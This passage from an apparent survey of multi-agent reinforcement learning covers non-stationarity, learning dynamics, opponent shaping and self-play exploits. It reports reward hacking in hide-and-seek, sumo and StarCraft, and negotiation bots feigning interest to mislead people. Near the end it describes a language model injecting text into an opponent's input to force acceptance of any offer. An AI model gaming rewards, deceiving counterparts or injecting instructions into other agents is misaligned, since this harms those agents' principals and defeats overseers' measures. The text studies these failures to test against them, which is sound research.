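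Performative reinforcement learning is the theory of learning in an environment that responds to the learner's policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one in the environment it brings about, and performatively optimal if it earns the most when every policy is evaluated in the environment that policy brings about. Both of A's habits are stable, but only the corridor is optimal. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods all retrained repeatedly on fresh data to find policies that were stable but not necessarily optimal. Such retraining would leave A on the stairs because that habit is already stable.

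Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to several learners in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*. In a potential game, a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. They proved that a stable joint policy exists if the environment does not react too sharply, and that agents learning independently approach one, with an extra error that vanishes as the environment's reaction does. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a wider class of games. Its definition of stability evaluates an alternative policy in the environment that the current policies produced and ignores how the environment would respond to the alternative, which is why the stairs count as stable.

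### Failure of the covariate-shift assumption

Amodei and colleagues discussed a standard way to cope with distributional shift. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the quantity to predict, $p_0$ the training distribution and $p^*$ the later one. The covariate-shift assumption is

$$p_0(y\mid x)=p^*(y\mid x).$$

If inputs become more or less common but each input still leads to the same results, a designer can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and estimate performance under the new conditions from the old data. Amodei and colleagues called the assumption that results stay the same very strong and untestable, and warned that it could lead to silent failures.

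For agent $i$, the input is the pair $(s,a_i)$ and the result is $s'$, so $p(y\mid x)$ is $P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)$. Co-learners change this distribution, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also explains. Statisticians call this change concept shift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines as a change in $p(y\mid x)$ while $p(x)$ stays the same.

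Suppose robot A logged 1,000 trips down the corridor with a full bucket, 100 of them on a wet floor, before robot B started mopping early. If A makes the same trips as often as before, every weight equals 1, so the re-weighted estimate of the chance of a wet floor stays at 10%, while the true chance is now 80%. An alarm triggered only by unusual inputs would not go off either, because the corridor, the bucket and the hour all look normal.

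In principle, adding B's action to the input restores the assumption, since $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ has not changed. But A must choose its action before it sees B's, so it needs an up-to-date prediction of B's policy. The weights also become very large for actions that B rarely took during training, and there is no data to re-weight for actions that B never took. An agent often faces this last problem when it meets an unfamiliar partner.

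### Matching pennies

In one of the simplest games, the learners keep changing their behavior and never settle. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Two robots play this game if one tries to work in the same room as the supply trolley and the other pushes the trolley and works faster alone.

Let player 1 show heads with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and player 2 with probability $\tfrac12+y$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$, as in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011). The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both toss fair coins. Under gradient learning, each player shifts its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff, as if the other's policy were fixed. That direction is $4y$ for player 1 and $-4x$ for player 2. With step size $\eta$ and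 simultaneous updates,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+4\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-4\eta\,x_t.$$

With $\eta=\tfrac14$ and a start very near the equilibrium, the first eight updates are as follows.

| Update | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 46% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 6 | 50% | 66% |
| 7 | 66% | 66% |
| 8 | 82% | 50% |

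Player 1 leans towards heads, so player 2 moves towards tails to avoid a match. Player 1 follows towards tails, and player 2 moves back towards heads. After eight updates player 1 is leaning towards heads again, but at 82% instead of 52%. Squaring and adding the two update rules shows that $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+16\eta^2$ with each update. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it, and it widens until the policies reach the limits of 0% and 100%. Neither player makes a mistake with respect to its own objective. The better side for player 1 is tails at update 2 and heads at update 6, because the change in player 2's policy has reversed player 1's effective environment.

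If the players take turns instead of updating simultaneously, so that player 2 responds to player 1's new policy, they return to 52% and 50% after six rounds with the same starting point and step size. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that turn-taking keeps play on such bounded cycles in two-player zero-sum games if the steps are not too large. It also describes earlier proofs that simultaneous updates drift outwards for a broad family of learning rules, even with shrinking steps. One of these rules is multiplicative weights, which scales the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its reward. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), play under this rule ends up fluctuating near the edge of the range even when the equilibrium is in the middle.

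*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) shows that in any two-player, two-action game, gradient learners with very small or shrinking steps receive, on average, the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium, even if their policies cycle forever. A supervisor who looked only at these averages would conclude that the game in the table is even, but at update 8 an opponent that always showed tails would win 0.64 points a round.

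Gradient learners can also cycle in games that are not zero-sum. They cannot cycle in a potential game, because they are all in effect increasing the same function. Other games have no such shared function, and *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that learning in them can end in a permanent cycle.

### Conditions under which learning settles

Most guarantees are based on regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero. If both players of a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, the average of their policies over time approaches a Nash equilibrium. The policies themselves can still cycle as described above while their average converges.

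Other algorithms make the policies themselves converge in two-player zero-sum games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) names two of them, the extragradient method and optimistic gradient descent. Both correct each step so that it points slightly towards the equilibrium, whereas the plain rule in the table steps away from it.

How fast this works depends on what the agents can observe. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers players who see only their own rewards and do not coordinate their learning. After $T$ rounds, the error of the average policy can shrink like $T^{-1/2}$, but the error of the current policy can shrink no faster than $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average policy and 100 million for the current policy. As one player nears its equilibrium policy, the other player's actions all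 earn almost the same reward, so that player has little to learn from. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) recovers the faster rate for the current policy if each player also sees the other's actions. This is a reason for designers to let agents observe one another's actions.

The guarantees are weaker with more players or mixed motives. On average, no-regret learners in any game approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This outcome can be poor for every agent. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that if the number of players is large compared with the number of actions each has, one simple rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in non-randomised policies in nearly all games that have such an equilibrium.

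A guarantee of convergence in every game looks unlikely. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents games in which no learning rule converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) narrowed that result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. The 2022 proof depends on a strict definition of convergence and on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has. For ordinary games, they describe rules that do converge, such as picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But computing a single step of that rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. They conjecture that every rule that always converges is impractical to compute, provided that standard assumptions about which problems are hard are correct.

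### How temporary exploration can change the outcome

Even where agents provably settle, they may settle on a bad equilibrium, and exploration can decide which one they reach. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed this with a smooth version of Q-learning. Each agent keeps a running score for every action and chooses actions with higher scores more often. If $x_j$ is the probability that the agent gives to action $j$, $u_j$ that action's current expected reward and $\bar u$ the agent's average reward, the probabilities change according to

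$$\frac{\dot x_j}{x_j}=\beta\,(u_j-\bar u)-\alpha\Big(\ln x_j-\sum_l x_l\ln x_l\Big).$$

The left side is the growth rate of $x_j$. The first term on the right makes an action more frequent if it earns more than average. The second pushes the probabilities back towards equality, because a rare action has a very negative logarithm and so gets a boost. The constant $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent responds to reward, and $\alpha$ how fast it forgets. Their ratio $\delta=\alpha/\beta$ is the exploration rate. The agents come to rest where

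$$x_j=\frac{e^{u_j/\delta}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\delta}},$$

which game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. As $\delta$ approaches zero, these resting points approach Nash equilibria. If $\delta$ is very large, the agents choose almost at random.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that agents with this rule always settle when they play a potential game. One of their examples is the stag hunt, which can describe two robots that each choose between moving a heavy cabinet to clean behind it and mopping alone. Moving the cabinet takes both robots, and if both mop, they compete for the same floor.

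| | B goes to the cabinet | B mops |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the cabinet | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A mops | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1.5 each |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to go to the cabinet, and also for both to mop. The cabinet equilibrium gives twice the reward, but mopping is safer. Against a partner that chooses between the two by coin toss, mopping earns 1.75 on average and going to the cabinet earns 1.5. Game theorists call the safer equilibrium risk-dominant. Going to the cabinet has the higher expected reward only if the partner goes there more than 60% of the time.

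Suppose both robots explore at the same rate and each goes to the cabinet with probability $x$. The cabinet earns $3x$ and mopping $2x+1.5(1-x)$, so the resting points satisfy

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{2.5x-1.5}{\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.36$, one stable solution has both robots at the cabinet about 85% of the time. At $\delta=0.37$ that solution no longer exists, and the only one left has them there about 2% of the time. If the rate stays above the threshold, which is near 0.363, long enough for the robots to drift to mopping, lowering it again does not bring them back, because mopping is stable at low rates too. Once exploration stops, each robot earns 1.5 instead of 3. Catastrophe theory, which appears in the full title of Leonardos and Piliouras's work, is the mathematics of how a smooth change in a setting can produce a sudden change in the outcome.

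One agent can cause the jump alone. If B barely explores, A has to explore much more for this to happen, at a rate of roughly 2.5. Once A goes to the cabinet less than 60% of the time, B learns to mop.

Leonardos and Piliouras also proved that the loss has no upper limit. For any number $M$, they construct a game in which the good equilibrium pays each agent $2M$ and the safe one pays 2, and a burst of exploration moves the agents from the first to the second. With $M=50$, each agent's payoff drops from 100 to 2. Changing one payoff in the game from 0 to 1.5 makes the better equilibrium the safe one as well, and the same burst then moves agents that start at the worse equilibrium from 2 to $2M$. Exploration tends to move agents to the less risky equilibrium, so it helps if that equilibrium also pays more.

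This rule applies when the agents agree on which outcome is better. If they disagree, the result depends on when and how strongly each explores. In a simulated game with ten actions per agent and a best possible value of 10, a strong burst of exploration by both agents brought every run to the best outcome. When one agent explored more weakly, every run ended at 9.561, including those that had started close to the best outcome.

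Exploration can also stabilize a system, so a low exploration rate is not necessarily the cautious setting. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove proved in *Exploration-exploitation In Multi-agent Competition* (2021) that the same rule converges to a unique resting point in a family of competitive games that includes matching pennies, if every agent keeps exploring.

### Safety bounds for a single agent

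Amodei and colleagues suggested letting an agent explore freely within a region where it can recover from even the worst action. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything. If a second quadcopter is learning in the same airspace, the boundary of the first one's safe region depends on the second one's behavior and moves as the second one learns.

In the cabinet game, a single-agent bound can be far too low. Suppose the designer assumes that B always goes to the cabinet, and lets A try mopping 45% of the time. A loses one point on each try, so the expected loss is 0.45 points a round and should end when A stops exploring. But if B is also learning, it switches to mopping, because A is now at the cabinet only 55% of the time. A then loses 1.5 points a round, over three times the bound, and the loss continues after exploration ends.

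Testing may also miss dangerous combinations of actions. Suppose each of $N$ agents, with probability $\varepsilon$, picks an action at random from $m$ options. *Kant-Q* (2026), which presents an algorithm for games in which all agents have the same role, gives the probability that they all try a given action that none of them currently prefers as $(\varepsilon/m)^N$ per visit to a state. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and five actions, this happens once in 2,500 visits for two agents and once in about six million for four, so a clean training record may mean only that the combination never came up.

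*Kant-Q* can avoid the delay by giving all the agents the same random seed, so that they try the same action at the same time. This restores a known rate of learning, but it covers only combinations in which every agent takes the same action. It would also be the wrong method where that causes damage, for example if a floor warps when two robots mop it on the same morning.

A designer can instead demand a bound that holds whatever the others do:

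$$\max_{a_{-i}}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\le\epsilon.$$

Because $P_i$ is an average over the others' actions, the probability of immediate harm cannot exceed its value under the worst single combination of those actions, whatever policies the others follow. Relying on this bound would make robot A very cautious, since it could hardly enter any corridor that B might mop. The bound also does not prevent the move from the cabinet to mopping, in which no single step is harmful. The alternative is to limit the agents' combined behaviour, as some constrained learning algorithms do in simulation.

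### Opponent shaping

If an agent's policy affects what its co-learners learn, it can also learn to steer them. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this, known as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their long-run rewards. A naive learner changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead raises

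$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the opponent's predicted next learning step and $\nabla_{\theta_2}$ gives the direction in which the opponent's reward rises fastest. Since $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can choose its own policy for the lesson that the other will draw from it.

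Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. In 81% of runs, the LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move. LOLA also stopped the cycling in repeated matching pennies. Pairs of LOLA agents reached the equilibrium of choosing heads or tails with equal probability in 98.8% of runs, while naive pairs never did.

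In the prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA agent averaged a reward of −1.28 when steering a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other. The steered agent gained because this game rewards cooperation, but the method doesn't ensure that it will gain in other games.

The original method, LOLA, assumes a known learning rule, depends on noisy estimates and looks only one update ahead, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to infer those parameters from behaviour. *COLA* (2022) adds that two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is naive. Later methods removed some of these obstacles by learning through trial and error how to influence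 the other agent's whole course of learning. A version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) handles more than two agents.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma without any explicit model of the opponent's learning. The agents chose each action from the full history of play. Half of their games were against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Because the agents did not know which they faced, they learned to work it out during the game and adapt.

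The team then froze one such agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation until both cooperated. This cooperation depended on training against varied opponents. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that were told whom they faced, ended in mutual defection.

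The frozen agent adapted only within a game, so its parameters never changed while the other agent exploited it. Large language models also adapt to the text they receive during a conversation. Freezing such a model after testing fixes how it responds to a history of play, but other agents can still learn which histories lead it to act in their favour.

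## Simulated experiments: exploits that emerge in self-play

Self-play has produced some of the strongest game-playing programs. It also finds strategies that the designers didn't expect, including some that score well only because of a bug or a weak opponent.

### How each solution becomes the next problem

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues introduced the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another. They illustrated it with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. When an opponent places white stones, every good arrangement for one player becomes an obstacle for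 the other.

When one side finds a winning strategy, the other side's reward falls. The losing side's learning algorithm then reinforces any change in behaviour that wins back some games. Once the losing side has found such a change, the first side's strategy stops working and the roles reverse. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because each agent reaches new situations by pursuing reward while the other changes what earns it.

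This is also why self-play can search for bugs more thoroughly than training on a fixed task. An agent with a fixed task has little reason to try anything else once it earns the full score, so if it finds an honest solution first, it may not discover a bug. In self-play, one side is usually losing, and exploiting a bug that wins games raises its score just as a clever manoeuvre would. Changing tasks has a similar advantage in self-play training of language models. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent that both planted and repaired software bugs did better than one that only repaired bugs from earlier runs.

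However, the search favours bugs that help one side win, and it can stall if the learners cycle, as in matching pennies, or forget old strategies.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. A physics engine computes how the agents and objects move and collide. Agents can move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

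A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Any agent that strays too far outside the play area receives −10. The reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps, yet six stages of strategy emerged:

| Stage | Games played, roughly | New strategy |
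|---|---|---|
| 1 | from the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them. |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them. |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts. |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the forts. |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building. |

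The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The other figures come from Baker and colleagues, who had expected stage 4 to be the last.

Stage 5, which the team called box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground. If it grabs a box while standing on it, the box moves too. The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The quirk was there from the first game, but the seekers took hundreds of millions of games to exploit it, probably because ramps were an easier way in until the hiders took them away.

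A smaller experiment would have missed the exploit. Agents trained with batches a quarter of the normal size or smaller did not even reach stage 4. Agents trained with one per team and no walls went through only two stages. Finding no exploits in a short or simplified training run is therefore weak evidence that a simulator has no exploitable flaws.

The reward curve would not have shown the quirk either. Baker and colleagues warn that reward is ambiguous when several agents learn, because both sides can improve while the score stays level. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers had to watch the games and track how far the objects moved.

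The agents found other flaws too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, describes an early version of the arena that had no boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, and always won. The technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's post, describes endless running with a box as rare. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

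One surprising strategy did not exploit a bug. In a variant of the game, the seekers earned points by collecting food from the middle of the arena, and the hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. When the researchers penalised hiders for going near the walls at any time during the game, the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers with a long box, although this took about twice as much training.

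### Reward hacking or legitimate play

Whether a strategy is reward hacking depends on the purpose of the reward. The researchers wanted this reward to make hiders stay hidden and seekers find them, and also to teach agents skills that make sense in a physical world.

| Strategy | What made it possible | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Locking the ramps away | The ordinary rules | Legitimate play |
| Running away forever | A missing boundary | Reward hacking, since the hiders score without having to outwit a searcher |
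| Forcing ramps through the wall | An error in simulated collisions | Legitimate aim, but impossible outside the simulator |
| Launching off a wall | An error in simulated collisions | Real success at finding hiders, by impossible means |
| Box surfing | Movement without contact with the ground | Real success at finding hiders, by impossible means |
| Walling in the seekers | The seekers' inability to move during preparation | Legitimate play, since the food stays safe |

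Box surfing is the hardest case to classify. Baker and colleagues count it among the six stages of emergent strategy, but also list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable. The seekers do find the hiders, so the score measures what it should within the game. But a search robot trained this way would rely on a manoeuvre it cannot perform. For safety, a strategy should be judged by whether it would still work where the designer means to use the agent, and by that standard box surfing is reward hacking.

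Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in a reward from flaws in an environment, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. The hide-and-seek developers changed both to stop agents from running endlessly, adding walls to the arena and a penalty to the reward.

### Simulated wrestling and penalty kicks

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had earlier trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in four one-on-one contests, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. A sumo wrestler wins 1,000 points by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring, and the opponent loses 1,000. If they draw, both lose 1,000 points.

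A body that cannot yet stand will almost never win by chance, so the team added a temporary reward for basic skills:

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R.$$

Here $s_t$ rewards actions such as standing and moving towards the centre of the ring. $R$, the result of the contest, counts only at the final step $T$. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training, after which only winning matters. The agents then learned moves that no part of the reward describes. A wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged, and a kicker moved quickly left and right to fool the goalkeeper.

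Agents that kept the temporary reward throughout training learned to exploit it. Wrestlers just stood and moved towards the centre, and goalkeepers stayed upright without defending. These agents lost by a clear margin to agents trained mainly to win. In this case, competition exposed reward hacking because an opponent that gains from an agent's failures will take advantage of them, whereas a proxy reward for standing does not drop when the agent stops trying to win.

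Winning is itself a proxy, because it measures skill only against the opponents an agent happens to meet. Bansal and colleagues found that after long training, policies became good against their own partner but did not generalise to opponents from other training runs. They compared ways of choosing training opponents by letting the resulting sumo wrestlers fight each other:

| Training opponents | Humanoid win rate | Ant win rate |
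|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Versions from the latest fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Versions from the latest half of training | 63% | 36% |
| Versions from all of training | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest version of the opponent worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of version differed between them. The team suggests that an early ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an early humanoid falls over by itself, so its opponent learns nothing.

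Self-play also taught skills that were useful without an opponent. In simulated gusts of wind at the weakest force tested, a humanoid trained in sumo stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for one trained only to walk. An agent can thus learn both general skills and ways to exploit an opponent's habits in the same training run, and the win rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

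### Negotiation bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook studied agents with partly conflicting goals. Two negotiators exchange messages in English to divide five to seven items, consisting of books, hats and balls. Each negotiator has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

The team first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team then used reinforcement learning to raise its score in practice negotiations. In some versions, the model also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages.

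The bots that pursued points learned to feign interest in worthless items. In one negotiation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. The bot offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it offered the books as a concession, kept both hats and scored 10. The person scored 6, but would have scored 8 if each side had taken one hat. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training data were generally honest.

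Feigned interest isn't clearly reward hacking, because the bot's task was to win points and it won them. It is closer to a side effect, because it harms the other negotiator, whose interests the bot's reward leaves out. If the designer also wanted an honest negotiator, the reward didn't include honesty.

The bots drifted from English when both partners learned. Their reward depended on the deal, not on whether people could understand their messages. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) printed an exchange in which one bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words. The repetition may have carried meaning. According to Dazed's *Facebook kills bots after they create their own language*, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of repeating a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. Dazed's headline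 is wrong, since the marketing site Netimperative noted that reports of Facebook shutting the experiment down were false.

To keep the bots speaking English, Lewis and colleagues trained only one of them and left the other frozen as the original model that imitated human messages. They also trained the learning bot to imitate human messages again after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. These measures kept the language readable, but freezing one bot gave the other a fixed opponent to exploit.

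| Bot | Score against the frozen imitator | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Failed negotiations count as zero in these scores. After reinforcement learning, the bot outscored its training partner, the imitator, by 2.9 points, but it trailed people by 0.7. It had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked on the imitator, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The version with planning beat people on average, but it scored slightly less than the plain imitator had against people, and its human partners scored 1.6 points less than the imitator's. The main effect of its harder bargaining was to lower both sides' scores through failed deals.

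### Three routes and how to test for them

The agents in these experiments can score well in three ways that defeat the purpose of the score. They can exploit the simulator, exploit a weakness in a partner, or settle with the partner on a private convention that is useless for the task.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests testing for a simulator exploit by trying to reproduce the behaviour with a hand-written script. If a simple script can also push a ramp through a wall, the simulator is at fault. It also recommends logging real measures of success separately from the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an exploit in a combat benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II. A team of learning agents appeared to be training well, and rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's competent built-in program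 then took over and fought for them. A separate log of which program was giving the orders would have exposed this immediately.

Testing an agent against held-out opponents, which it never met in training, can reveal that it is exploiting a partner's weakness. The negotiation bot, for example, outscored its training partner but scored lower than the people it negotiated with. The held-out opponents must differ from the training partners in a way that exposes the exploitation. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes an agent that exploits naive learners but cooperates with copies of itself, so a test against copies alone would miss the exploitation. A harsher test is to search for an opponent that can beat the trained agent.

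A private convention is harder to detect because both partners score well. Replacing one partner with an outsider shows whether the convention works with anyone else, but a fall in score could also mean that one partner had been exploiting the other. The designer therefore also needs a measure of the real task that is hidden from the agents and excluded from their reward. For the negotiation bots, one such measure is how well they predict messages written by people. Their error rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, even with the partner frozen. The team cautioned that this might reflect different bargaining choices as well as worse English.

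Agents can also form a convention at the expense of a third. Dharna and colleagues describe this in a training method called PAIRED, in which one agent designs tasks for two others, the antagonist and the protagonist. The designing agent and the antagonist both earn

$$R_{\text{antagonist}}-R_{\text{protagonist}},$$

the difference between the two players' rewards. This should favour tasks that are possible but still too hard for the protagonist, which then learns from them. In a robot-control version, the designing agent could change the resistance of a joint while a player was moving. It appeared to tell the players apart, making the task easy for the antagonist and applying much stronger forces to the protagonist. The difference grew, but training failed. The researchers did not establish how it recognised the players, though the two may have given themselves away by visiting different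 states. A fixed set of ordinary tasks, never used in the reward, would show that the protagonist was not improving.

The evidence for the three routes is uneven. Researchers have observed and fixed simulator exploits, and the negotiation scores measure partner exploitation directly. For private conventions, Lewis and colleagues mention the drift from English only briefly and give no scores for it. According to Geeks are Sexy's *Bots Learn The Art Of The Deal* (2017), some of the garbled exchanges ended in a deal, though the bots often struggled to resolve deadlocks. This suggests that the bots had a working code, but it doesn't show how well the code worked.

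### Remedies and their side effects

Repairing the simulator is the most direct remedy, but each repair removes only one exploit. In the StarCraft benchmark, agents earned reward for damaging enemies whose shields grow back, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of winning. The designers dealt with that exploit and, separately, changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. In hide-and-seek, the hiders partly blocked an exploit themselves by locking the boxes. But a defence by another learning agent is less reliable than a repair, because it works only when that agent has time to use it.

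Freezing one partner prevents the two from developing a private language, but the bot can then overfit to that partner. Varying the partners counters this. Bansal and colleagues trained three wrestling policies together and chose each opponent at random from the group's current and past versions. The best humanoid from the group clearly beat the best one from separate self-play runs. For ants there was little difference, perhaps because their behaviour varies less from run to run.

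Collecting agents from many self-play runs doesn't guarantee variety. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tested a game with four equally rewarding conventions, some harder to find than others. Populations from self-play mostly settled on the easy ones, so the researchers tried giving rare conventions more weight in the population. *PopGen* (2026) trains an agent with a varied set of frozen partners and more often selects those the agent does badly with. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 varied partners and, to keep the test fair, evaluates with 16 others.

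Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured the effect of a growing set of opponents in Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and altered the programs, and a search kept the successful ones. When the search optimised against one fixed opponent, a typical program beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs, although 283 of the 294 lost to or drew with at least one of these specialists. When each new program instead had to face all its predecessors, later programs did better against human-written programs not used in training. Separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, so combining champions from several runs may add less variety than their number suggests.

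### Stronger agents and faster discovery

Recent work gives no reason to expect more capable agents to stop exploiting such flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. A language model's judgements of progress guided its exploration. The agent learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations and wait until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the program then counted as success. Earlier methods had not found this flaw in the same environment because they searched less effectively. This agent played alone, but in self-play both sides can get better at searching.

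Language models can now exploit a game while playing it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read its opponent's private instructions and learned the lowest amount the opponent needed. In another case, it found a way to insert text into the opponent's input and planned to make the opponent accept any offer, even zero. This combines a flaw in the environment with an attack on the other player, and testing against held-out opponents would not reveal it if they all played in the same flawed environment. The seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing, but a model that can inspect the files around a game may find a comparable flaw in its first game.

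## Simulated experiments: failure with unfamiliar partners and opponents

An agent can fail after training when it meets unfamiliar agents, even if its task, surroundings and policy stay the same. The probabilities of an agent's outcomes are averages over the other agents' policies, so its training partners' behaviour is part of the distribution on which it trained. Meeting different agents is therefore a distributional shift. Unlike non-stationarity during training, this shift can occur after every agent has stopped learning.

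### Agents from separate training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of the effect called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents several times with the same game and algorithm, changing only the random seed. Then they paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the average total reward.

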